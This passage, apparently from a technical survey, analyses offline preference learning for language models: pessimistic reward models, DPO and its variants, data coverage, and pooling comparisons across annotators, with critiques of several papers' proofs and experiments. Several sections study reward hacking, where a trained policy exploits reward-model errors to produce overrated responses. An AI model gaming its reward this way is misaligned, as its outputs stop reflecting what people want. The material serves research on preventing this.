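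$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ according to $r$, $\pi_r$ is best-of-*n* sampling with that reward, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss summed over the comparisons. The loss takes the place of the confidence set: the reward model may lower a response's reward, but it must pay for this with worse predictions of what people chose.

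In the A/B/O example, with O as the reference policy, minimizing the objective is equivalent to turning $1/\beta$ wins into losses for the response the policy would choose. If $1/\beta$ is 2, B's eight wins out of ten count as six, and its weight falls from 1.39 to 0.41. Taking two wins from A's roughly 569 changes its weight by less than 0.01. Once B's reward has fallen to A's level, lowering it further no longer shrinks the gap, so the adjustment stops there. B needs at least eight wins to stay ahead of A, the same threshold as with a 50% confidence interval. The developer therefore sets how cautious the learner is by choosing $\beta$, with the same trade-off as in the table above.

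Xu and colleagues prove that their learner does nearly as well as any best-of-*n* policy that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They measure coverage by how wrong a candidate reward could be about the difference between that policy and the reference policy, relative to its errors on the data. The result requires the true reward to be among the candidates. Like the earlier bounds, this one grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

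Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With best-of-*n* sampling, summaries chosen by the pessimistic reward model won more often than those chosen by the ordinary one at every sample size tested. The gain was 9.8 percentage points with 16 samples, 7.2 with 64, and 2.6 with 128.

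They then trained policies on each reward model using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows the win rate against human summaries and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

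Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model found responses that the model overrated, and its win rate collapsed. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward model avoided this and did well at a KL divergence of 114. This supports the earlier point about density ratios, by which such a divergence would be extremely poor coverage.

However, the method improved summaries little over the standard approach. The best result was 40.8% with the pessimistic reward and 40.2% with the ordinary reward. Against six other methods, its win rates ranged from 50.1% to 72.0%, so it was practically tied with the strongest. It had a clearer lead on a second task, writing positive film reviews from about a quarter of the usual training data, where it scored 98.3 for positive sentiment and the next best method, DPO, scored 95.0. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a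 few tasks and fairly small models. The experiments show that pessimism can stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, but because neither task varied which preference dimensions the comparisons covered, they don't show how it handles a dimension that people care about but the data rarely cover.

### Several objectives and whole trajectories

Pessimism also works for a learner with several objectives, such as helpfulness and safety. The learner can fit a separate reward and build a separate confidence set for each objective, then score a policy by the weighted sum of its worst cases. A policy's coverage factor is the same for both objectives if raters judge every pair on both. But if 990 pairs have helpfulness labels and only ten have safety labels, a policy can have a small penalty on helpfulness and a large one on safety. Adding the objectives together before fitting would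 hide this difference. The conservative version of the constrained method in the previous section uses the same idea.

Conversations and tasks with many steps, where people compare whole trajectories, are a harder case. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its steps. The feature difference is then the sum of the differences at each step, and the bound on the pessimistic learner's loss has the same form as before.

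The summing creates new ways for a dimension to be thin. If two conversations each contain one joke, at different points, their total joke features are equal, and comparing them gives no information about how people value jokes. The slope constant $\gamma$ can also become much smaller. With features and weights of length at most 1, the reward difference between two ten-step trajectories can reach 20, which makes $\gamma$ about two billionths. This is a worst case, and real differences may be far smaller, but the guarantee can quickly lose its practical meaning as trajectories get longer.

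How one measures coverage matters even more over many steps. Jiang and Xie give an example with one situation and two actions, where the recorded policy chose at random at every step. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action, importance weighting can use only trajectories where the recorded policy took that action every time. With 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million qualifies. But each action makes up half of the records, so a learner that estimates the value of each action separately has plenty of data.

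A similar exponential dependence appears when a learner trusts its estimates and relies on a KL penalty over many steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies two versions of an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from recorded rewards. Both achieve the same fast rate, but the guarantee for the version that trusts its estimates depends exponentially on the KL penalty and the number of steps, while the guarantee for the pessimistic version has no such explicit dependence.

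## Does training the policy directly on comparisons need wider coverage?

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. This takes less compute because training doesn't require generating or scoring new responses. But training then has no direct check on what happens to responses outside the dataset, and some theorists argue that DPO therefore needs data with much better coverage.

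DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\eta}$. Solving it for the reward gives $r(a) = \eta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ plus a constant, which is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels in a comparison. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for a comparison in which a person chose $a^+$ over $a^-$:

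$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\eta \log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_0(a^+)} - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_0(a^-)}\right).$$

The quantity $\eta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. (Most papers on DPO write $\beta$ for $\eta$.)

In the A/B/O example, DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward and then maximizing it under a KL penalty. The comparisons determine the ratios between the three probabilities, which must add up to one, so only one policy fits. If B wins seven of its ten comparisons and $\eta = 0.1$, that policy produces B 70% of the time, as in the previous section. So when a dimension is rarely compared but still present in the data, DPO is no worse than the two-stage method, at least in this simple case. Any difference between the two must come from responses that the comparisons leave out.

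### Responses outside the dataset

Suppose the dataset only compares A with O. The reference policy gives A and O 49.5% of the time each, and gives C, a response nobody compared, 1% of the time. With $\eta = 0.1$, DPO's loss is lowest when A is about 20 times as likely as O. A policy that gives A 94.3%, O 4.7% and C 1% of the time has this ratio. So does one that gives A 9.5%, O 0.5% and C 90% of the time, and the loss is the same for both.

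Training may never reach the second policy. If each response has its own parameter, each gradient descent step raises A's parameter by as much as it lowers O's and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability then falls from 1% to about 0.4%. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so making one response less likely can make an unrelated one more likely. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that even the winning responses in the dataset became less likely during training, with the sharpest drop under offline methods. If winning and losing responses both lose probability, responses outside the dataset must gain it.

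### The argument for global coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that DPO needs global coverage, which they define with density ratios. There must be a constant $K_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} \le K_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy $\pi$ and every response $a$. One possible policy always gives the reference policy's rarest response, so the constant is at least one over that response's probability. If the reference policy gives B 0.5% of the time, as in the A/B/O example, this is 200. If the reference policy never gives some response, no constant is large enough.

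The counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose DPO learns an implicit reward that is too low by 0.01 for both of these, with $\eta = 0.1$. Each then has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have, and the third response gets the remaining 9.5%. Because the reference policy never produces the third response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's reward minus the KL penalty is $-\infty$, even though the implicit reward is off by only 0.01 on the responses that can appear in the data. If global coverage holds, the loss in penalized reward is at most of order $K_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses.

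Training a reward model and then training the policy online needs less coverage than training the policy directly on comparisons. During online training, the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them, so people don't have to label new data. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-m$ and $m$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2m/\eta$. The data then have to cover only policies within that limit, and a smaller constant replaces $K_{\text{glo}}$ in the bound.

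The difference between the two methods depends on the cap $m$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that online training would fail on the same counterexample if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers usually clip or normalize rewards. But a cap helps little if it is large compared with $\eta$. If a reward model wrongly gave C a score of 1 in the example above, the online policy would produce C 95% of the time. Song and colleagues also note that the density ratio can be exponentially large even among policies with a small KL divergence, so they have to assume that their smaller constant is reasonable.

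The counterexample is extreme. Its infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty, and the third response could be good. Real language models also give every response some probability, however small. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO's expected loss has a single best policy if both the reference policy and the source of the compared responses give every response a positive probability. But a finite dataset leaves out almost all possible responses, so without further restrictions many policies can still tie for the lowest loss.

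### When the policy can generalize

A policy with useful features can learn about a response that nobody compared, as with the reworded version of A earlier. Song and colleagues give an example of three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the data compare only the first two. The feature difference between the first and second responses is (½, −½), the same as between the second and third, so the comparisons also show how people value the third response. Suppose people's weights are (1, 10), which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as (10, 1), which would make the third response the worst, so they seem to be swapped.) DPO then correctly makes the third response more likely and the other two less likely, even though people prefer the second to the first. A drop in the probability of chosen responses is therefore not always a fault.

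A simulation tested this with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and online training both raised the probability of the best response while lowering the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In a second simulation, 500 responses had no shared features and the data covered half of them. DPO increased the average probability of the uncovered half, even though the data contained no information about their rewards.

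The second result is odd because uncovered responses became more likely. If the policy starts out uniform, with one parameter per response, plain gradient descent should make them less likely, for the same reason as with C above. The increase may depend on the optimizer or the starting point. Still, the first simulation matches the earlier feature-space measure of coverage.

### Adding unlabeled samples

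Song and colleagues' remedy is hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the KL penalty back to DPO. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw some comparisons from the dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Generate responses to the dataset's prompts from the current policy.
3. Use these responses to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, and add a multiple of it to the loss.

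HyPO needs no labels for the new responses and no reward model. In the example with C, the two policies that DPO could not distinguish have KL divergences of 0.5 and 3.9, so HyPO selects the one that rarely gives C.

The first experiment trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The second trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B for general chat.

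| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, summary win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, summary win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench (chat score out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 28.4% | 30.7% |

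The summary results are averages over three random seeds. For the smaller model, the standard deviations are about 2.5 percentage points, so the gain of 4.3 points is not very reliable. Llama scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before either kind of training, so HyPO only avoided the drop in score that DPO caused. On AlpacaEval, HyPO improved on Llama's original score of 26.0%.

These results don't show that coverage was the problem, because a stronger penalty inside DPO might also have kept the policy closer to the reference policy. HyPO's win rates are still lower than those of PPO, the online algorithm from the previous section. Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may not explain every benefit of online training. For example, they say a separate reward model might generalize better.

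HyPO protects a policy from drifting towards responses that the comparisons never constrained. Its KL penalty, like any other, also limits how often the policy gives B, whether or not people value B. But HyPO adds no evidence about the rarely compared dimension.

### Does coverage explain the gap in practice?

Tang and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons, then relabeled the data with it, treating its judgments as the true preferences. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabeled comparisons. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same comparisons and used it to judge the policy's own responses during training. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the loss of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic function with a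 squared error.

Across four tasks, online training gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. If the offline learner did worse only because its dataset contained too few kinds of responses, it should do as well as the online learner when trained on the online learner's data. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every response pair and label from the online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline learner on them. On most tasks this barely helped. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance fell considerably with more shuffling.

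The result has several exceptions. On a dataset of public votes on chatbot answers, training on the shuffled data nearly closed the gap with online training. It also nearly closed the gap with a simpler loss that only makes the winning response more likely. With policies of 11 billion parameters, the gap was much smaller on two of three tasks, so coverage may explain more of it for large models. Tang and colleagues note that they did not test state-of-the-art models. Today's are far larger, so their finding against coverage may not carry over.

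They also varied where the offline pairs came from. Training on high-quality pairs of responses from the best online policy improved the starting policy only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. The learner seems to benefit most from comparisons near its current policy, so the most useful comparisons change as the policy does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a well-chosen initial sampling policy, computed before training, can guarantee near-optimal coverage for all later rounds, though those rounds need fresh labels.

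Policies trained offline predicted which response in the dataset had won with 60–70% accuracy, compared with around 50% or lower for policies trained online, but they were worse at writing responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that no theory guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward. A developer therefore can't take good predictions on held-out comparisons as evidence that the policy will behave well.

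None of these experiments varied how often the comparisons tested a particular preference dimension. The online learner's labels came from a model trained on the same comparisons the offline learner used, so online training added no evidence about what people want. If only ten comparisons had tested B, the smaller preference model would have been as uncertain about B as the offline policy, and online training could have reinforced any mistake it made about B thousands of times.

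### The shape of the loss

Some of DPO's trouble comes from its loss rather than its data. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, measure how far a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is from a benchmark $\pi^*$. For DPO, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, this benchmark is the best policy under the KL penalty. If the expected training loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the average KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from $\hat\pi$ is at most

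$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{K\varepsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\,\frac{K\varepsilon}{c}.$$

Here $K$ measures how well the data cover the benchmark policy, $c$ is the curvature of the loss, and $R$ limits how large the policies' log-probabilities can get.

The limit on log-probabilities means that every policy gives every response a probability of at least $e^{-R/4}$. If the reference policy obeys the same limit, no density ratio can exceed $e^{R/4}$, which is a weak form of global coverage. In that case, the result is consistent with Song and colleagues, even though it requires the data to cover only one policy. The factor $e^R$ arises because this global coverage is so weak.

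Curvature matters because the logistic loss flattens once the policy separates winners from losers by a wide margin. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize posts, using either the logistic loss of DPO or the squared loss of IPO. Quality peaked after 2,000 steps and then collapsed with the logistic loss, whereas with the squared loss it improved about as quickly at first and then stayed stable. The log-probability gap between winners and losers, which they used to estimate $R$, reached 73 with the logistic loss but only 4.7 with the squared loss. The curvature was 0.0007 with the logistic loss and 2 with the squared loss. At $R = 73$, the factor $e^R/2$ is around $10^{31}$, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

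Both runs used the same comparisons, so poor coverage alone can't explain the collapse. Tang and colleagues found a gap between online and offline training when they used the squared loss, so the collapse can't fully explain that gap.

The squared loss gives some protection in a direction with few comparisons. If B wins all ten of its comparisons, DPO's implicit reward for B grows without limit, while the squared loss has a finite optimum. But if B wins seven of the ten, the squared loss still overrates B, because its target log-ratio against O is proportional to $2 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$ for B and only about 0.15 for A. The squared loss also adds no information about how people value B.

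### Two ways a thin record can mislead

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two failures that can occur when a response has few comparisons. In *Type I reward hacking*, a poor response looks good by chance, and training makes the policy more likely to produce it. In *Type II reward hacking*, a good response looks bad by chance, and training makes the policy less likely to produce it, even though the initial model may already have favored it.

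The A/B/O example can produce both failures. In the first, which is the familiar one, a worthless B wins most of its ten comparisons. In the second, a valuable B loses most of them, and a model that used to give B often would learn to give it less. As in the previous section, pessimism makes the first failure rarer and the second more common.

They prove that DPO, IPO and several related methods can fail in both ways, using three-response problems with rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I problem, most of the data cover the best response, and a poor one appears in only one comparison. With probability at least about 10%, the learned policy loses more than 0.15 in expected reward. In the Type II problem, the initial model is already the best available, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1 with the same minimum probability. These failures occur with bounded parameters and a finite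 KL divergence, so they are more realistic than Song and colleagues' counterexample.

Their method, POWER-DL, has a part for each failure. The first, POWER, trains the policy against pessimistic estimates of the reward. It replaces the penalty for leaving the initial model with a weighted entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over different responses. The policy can then move far from the initial model where the data support this, and Rashidinejad and Tian prove that it competes with the best policy the data cover. The second part, dynamic labels, gradually changes the recorded choices during training so that untrustworthy comparisons stop affecting the policy, which then stays near the initial model on those responses.

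Across several settings, POWER-DL outscored DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard. Both chat benchmarks measure overall quality rather than any rarely compared dimension. POWER protects the policy from overrating a dimension with few comparisons. Dynamic labels preserve what the initial model already did, including any mistake about B.

### A stronger penalty for rare responses

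Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy near its data. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), needs only a one-line change to DPO. Write $z = \pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ for the density ratio. DPO's implicit reward is $\eta \log z$, and χPO replaces it with

$$\eta\,(z + \log z),$$

with a cap on the difference between two responses. As with the squared-deviation penalty in the previous section, the density ratio then no longer grows exponentially with the reward.

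χPO is named after the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average density ratio under the learned policy rather than with the ratio's logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on this average for the target policy alone, so χPO needs only single-policy coverage. They also show that another common fix, adding a term that makes chosen responses more likely, doesn't achieve this guarantee unless the policies satisfy an assumption that language models don't meet.

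The guarantee assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy. Developers often use comparisons of other models' responses. When they do, a response can be rare in the data but common in the reference policy. Rashidinejad and Tian's Type I failure includes this case and affects χPO when $\eta$ is at most one third.

The table shows how much this matters in the A/B/O example, where B has won seven of ten comparisons and $\eta = 0.1$. In the middle column, the reference policy produces each response as often as it appears in the data. In the last column, it produces each a third of the time. The last row shows robust DPO, described next, with an uncertainty allowance of about two standard errors.

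| Method | Gives B, if B is rare in the reference policy | Gives B, if the reference policy is uniform |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70% | 99.6% |
| χPO | 3% | 94% |
| Robust DPO | 3.5% | 78% |

χPO protects the policy when B is rare in both the data and the reference policy, but not when only the data lack B. The protection also depends on $\eta$: in the middle column, lowering it to 0.01 raises χPO's share of B from 3% to 26%. Its penalty never uses the number of comparisons, so it can't learn more about B or even measure how uncertain B is.

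### Discounting uncertain responses

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, do use the counts. For each response, they compute an uncertainty radius $\kappa(a)$ and train for the worst reward within that distance of the estimate. The resulting policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each probability multiplied by a factor and then rescaled:

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{DPO}}(a)\; e^{-\kappa(a)/\eta}.$$

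A developer can therefore apply it to a finished DPO model without retraining. The radius comes from a graph in which responses are points and the number of comparisons determines the strength of each link. A response with only weak links gets a large radius.

In the A/B/O example, this penalizes B less than the pessimistic learner of the previous section does. That learner uses O as a fixed reference, whereas this method makes the rewards of all the responses add up to zero, so uncertainty about B also makes the rewards of A and O uncertain. B's radius is therefore only about twice A's, although its weight has ten times the standard error. With an allowance of two standard errors, B loses about 0.41 relative to A, compared with about 1.1 when O is the reference, so robust DPO still gives B 78% of the time with a uniform reference policy.

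Ahmed and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world with risky and safe actions and very uneven numbers of comparisons. It earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. This is one of the few experiments here with deliberately uneven coverage, but each action was a separate case with no shared features.

The language model test is much less informative. It used the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaced the graph-based radius with a score for how ambiguous each comparison was to the model. The model's preference accuracy was 0.58 with or without the adjustment, with a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.67, which includes chance.

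The graph would be hard to use for language models. The proof requires links that connect all the responses to a prompt, but a typical dataset compares only two of the many possible responses, and a newly generated response has no links. A radius based on features would avoid this problem if the features captured the rarely compared dimension. Even then, the factor would only make the policy give B less often, and B's ten comparisons would still be the only evidence of what people think of it.

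## Can other people's comparisons fill the gaps?

One person may have made only ten comparisons involving jokes while another made 200. A learner can *pool* the two records and fit one set of weights to both. But if the second person values jokes differently, the learner gets a precise estimate that is wrong for the first.

Call the person the learner is choosing for the test user. Suppose the test user compared B with O $n$ times, another person did so $m$ times, and their true weights on B differ by $\Delta$. When choices are close to 50/50, the pooled estimate is roughly an average of the two weights in proportion to $n$ and $m$. Its mean squared error for the test user is about

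$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 \Delta^2 \;+\; \frac{4}{n+m},$$

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

When the test user's weight is estimated from ten of their own comparisons, its standard error is 0.63. Adding 200 comparisons from someone whose weight differs by 0.5 lowers the root-mean-square error to about 0.50. If the test user has made 100 comparisons, adding the same 200 raises the error from 0.20 to about 0.35.

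Rearranging the formula shows that pooling helps only if

$$|\Delta| \;<\; 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}},$$

which is 0.65 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. The right side is also the standard error of the difference between the two people's separate estimates. So when pooling would help, the difference is usually too small for their choices to reveal. The learner has to judge their similarity from something else, such as how they chose in other dimensions.

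A smaller average error also doesn't guarantee a better choice. In the A/B/O example, the test user's weight is 0.3 on A and 0 on B. The table shows the result when the learner pools the ten comparisons of B with 200 from someone else and then treats the estimate as correct.

| Data on B | Typical error | Learner wrongly picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Test user's ten comparisons | 0.63 | 38% |
| Plus 200 from someone with a weight of 0 | 0.14 | 2% |
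| Plus 200 from someone with a weight of 0.5 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Plus 200 from someone with a weight of −0.5 | 0.50 | almost never |

The person in the third row raises the estimate to about 0.48, above A's 0.3. The learner's estimate is now better on average, but its choices are much worse.

The learner can also pool partially. If it knew that the two weights differ by about 0.5, it could average the two estimates, counting the other person's for 60% and the test user's for 40%, which would lower the typical error to 0.40. It can't learn this difference from one other person, but it can use data from many people to estimate how much people differ in general. Suppose 40 people each made ten comparisons of B. If they all had the same weight, chance alone would give their estimates a variance of about 0.4. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences between people. The learner can then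 move each person's estimate towards the group average, and move it further when people differ less. The result will still be inaccurate for a person with unusual preferences and few comparisons.

### Linking people with similar estimates

Liu and colleagues try to find the right people to pool with. They assume that people fall into groups with identical preferences, and that the learner knows neither the groups nor how many there are. Their algorithm, Off-C²PL, has five steps:

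1. For each person $u$, fit the weights $\hat w_u$ by maximum likelihood with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on long weight vectors.
2. Compute a confidence radius $c_u$, which limits how far $\hat w_u$ is likely to be from the truth.
3. Link two people if their estimates are close even after allowing for both radii:

$$\|\hat w_u - \hat w_v\| \;<\; \tau - \alpha\,(c_u + c_v).$$

4. Pool the test user's comparisons with those of everyone directly linked to them, and fit the weights again.
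5. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic score, using the pooled information matrix.

The threshold $\tau$ sets how different two linked people may be, and $\alpha$, which is at least 1, sets how cautious the linking is. If all the radii are valid, any two linked people have true weights that differ by less than $\tau$. The radius is

$$c_u = \frac{2\sqrt{L_u} + \sqrt{\kappa\lambda}}{\kappa\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(M_u)}}, \qquad L_u = d\log\!\Big(1+\frac{4\kappa}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{N_u}{d}\Big) + 2\log(2U/\delta),$$

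where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons the person made, $U$ is the number of people, and $\kappa$ is the slope constant of about 0.105 from the first section. The matrix $M_u$ is the person's information matrix plus $\lambda/\kappa$ in every direction. Earlier clustering methods typically assumed that everyone's data covered every dimension, so they could base the radius on the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues drop that assumption and use the smallest eigenvalue instead.

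### Noise, bias and coverage

With high probability, the suboptimality for the test user is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(1 + \tau\sqrt{N_{\text{diff}}}\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\tilde M)}}\right).$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the pooled information matrix, $N_{\text{diff}}$ is the number of pooled comparisons from people with different preferences, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms. The 1 in the numerator represents the noise in people's choices, and the term with $\tau$ is the bias. The denominator measures coverage, which grows as the learner pools more data. Raising the threshold therefore improves coverage but may add bias.

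If $\tau$ is no larger than the smallest difference between any two groups, nobody from another group is included and the bias disappears. But this relies on people in a group having identical weights. If everyone is at least slightly different, each person is a group of one, and a threshold low enough to remove the bias also prevents any pooling. Liu and colleagues argue that the algorithm still works then, because people with similar preferences add a lot of coverage and only a little bias.

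The bias can be concentrated in the rarely compared dimension. In the A/B/O example, if another person adds 200 comparisons of B to the test user's 1,000 comparisons, that person supplies 17% of the data but 95% of the evidence about B and none about A. A developer who looks only at the overall share will underestimate how much the estimate of B depends on the other person.

Pessimism doesn't correct for this bias, because the penalty in step 5 accounts only for noise. With only the test user's data, a learner that uses a 95% interval wrongly picks B 0.1% of the time. After pooling that data with data from the person whose weight is 0.5, it does so roughly 20% of the time, because the interval is narrower and centered on the wrong value.

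Liu and colleagues also give a sharper bound that depends on how well the pooled data cover a single policy. The theorem states this bound for the learned policy, but the last line of the proof uses the best policy. The best-policy version holds if all the pooled people share the test user's preferences. Otherwise, the proof has a leftover bias term that depends on coverage of the learned policy, and the last line replaces this with coverage of the best policy without justification. The bound based on the smallest eigenvalue still holds, but it requires global coverage. The proof also omits a factor of $1/\kappa$ from the bias, which makes the bias term about 9.5 times too small in the version with explicit constants.

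### The people who most need neighbors

The linking rule is harder to satisfy for people with a thin dimension. Such a person has a small $\lambda_{\min}(M_u)$ and therefore a large radius, which makes the right side of the rule small or negative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two people with the same preferences can be linked only if both have sufficiently informative data.

The formula for the radius uses worst-case constants, so we first try the rule with more realistic radii of two standard errors. The test user's radius is then about 1.26, because they have only ten comparisons of B. Someone with 500 comparisons each of A and B has a radius of about 0.18. With $\tau = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the test user can be linked to this well-measured person only if their estimates are within 0.06 of each other, which would rarely happen even if their preferences were identical. Two well-measured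 people are linked if their estimates differ by less than 1.14. The rule therefore pools people who have plenty of their own data, even when their preferences are quite different, but leaves the test user unpooled.

The formula at the start of this section implies the reverse. With ten comparisons, the test user would benefit from the comparisons of someone whose weight differs by up to 0.65, whereas a person with 100 should use only those from people whose weights are much closer.

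The rule also excludes people whose data would complement the test user's. Someone who made 200 comparisons of B and none of A provides no evidence about A, so their radius is even larger than the test user's. Because the radius depends on the least-covered direction, a gap can block a link even if it affects no decision.

Earlier online methods used the opposite default, linking everyone and removing a link once the data showed a difference. Liu and colleagues reject this for fixed datasets because the removals are unreliable when there is little data per person. A person with ten comparisons would stay linked to almost everyone, including people with very different preferences. Under either default, ten comparisons are too few to identify who is similar.

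### Can the threshold be met?

The experiments used 768 dimensions and up to 1,000 comparisons per person. The theory assumes that features have length at most 1, so a feature difference has length at most 2. The eigenvalues of one person's information matrix therefore add up to at most 4,000, and the smallest of the 768 is at most about 5.2.

With 40 people, 95% confidence and $\lambda = 1$, this best case gives a radius of about 94, so linking any two people would require a threshold above 187. But the theory also assumes that weight vectors have length at most 1, so no two people can differ by more than 2. A stronger penalty reduces the radius, but only to about 7 at the largest penalty the theorem allows. The radius stays above 1 for any penalty, so every link needs a threshold above 2 and therefore doesn't guarantee any similarity.

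Under this formula, even in two dimensions, two people who each split their comparisons evenly between A and B would need about 460,000 comparisons each before the rule could link them at a threshold of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues analyze a special case in which the pairs come from a distribution that covers every direction, so the radius depends on the number of comparisons. Even with this coverage, their condition for linking requires more than 15 million comparisons per person in 768 dimensions.

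The preprint's appendix gives two rules for choosing the threshold when the differences between groups are unknown. Both come from *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group on learners that observe rewards directly. Both rules first find the people who demonstrably differ from the test user, which means the distance between their estimate and the test user's is greater than the two radii combined. The cautious rule sets the threshold to the smallest difference consistent with the data for any of these people, and the generous rule sets it to the smallest upper limit on their differences. Liu and colleagues recommend the cautious rule when bias is the main concern, as with raters from different regions, and the generous rule when data are sparse and people are fairly alike.

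If no user can be shown to differ from the test user, both rules set the threshold to zero, which links nobody. This would happen in the 768-dimensional case above, because with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty keeps any two estimates within about 75 of each other, while their radii add up to at least 187. Off-C²PL would then be the same as pessimistic learning from the test user's data alone.

The experiments must therefore have used smaller radii or a much larger threshold than the theory supports, but the preprint doesn't report the values. It also describes the effect of the threshold, $\tau$, backwards. In discussing an experiment that varied $\tau$, Liu and colleagues write that small values merge unrelated people and large values keep similar people apart. But raising $\tau$ makes the linking condition easier to meet, as their lemma and their advice on choosing the threshold confirm, so the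 formula is the better guide for tuning the method.

### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 40 simulated people in eight groups, and weights differed slightly within each group. Each person made 1,000 comparisons, and the learner received between 100 and 1,000 of them. The second experiment used human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

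Liu and colleagues report that Off-C²PL's suboptimality was lower than that of pessimistic learning from one person's data, by 3.39% on the simulated data and 86.2% on the Reddit data. The table converts the reported percentages for all the alternatives into multiples of Off-C²PL's suboptimality. Every method in the table chooses its policy pessimistically.

| Whose data the learner used | Simulated people | Reddit annotators |
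|---|---|---|
| People linked by Off-C²PL | 1 | 1 |
| The test user's only | 1.04 | 7.2 |
| A group found by k-means, a standard clustering method | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| A group found by DBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| The people with the most similar estimates | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Everyone's | 20 | 5.8 |

On the simulated data, pooling with the wrong people was far worse than not pooling. Using only the test user's data was competitive once the learner had more than 80% of the comparisons, but clearly worse when it had few. On the Reddit data, even pooling everyone's data was somewhat better than using one person's, perhaps because annotators mostly agree about what makes a good summary.

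The Reddit result is hard to interpret because nobody knows the annotators' true preferences. Liu and colleagues fitted a model to the full dataset by maximum likelihood and treated its policy as optimal. Off-C²PL reached a suboptimality near zero with about 400 comparisons per person, but this means only that it agreed with that model. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they fitted a separate model for each annotator. If one model covered everyone, a method that pools data would tend to agree with it more, whether or not it served individuals better. And if the full dataset has few comparisons along some dimension, the "optimal" policy is also less reliable there.

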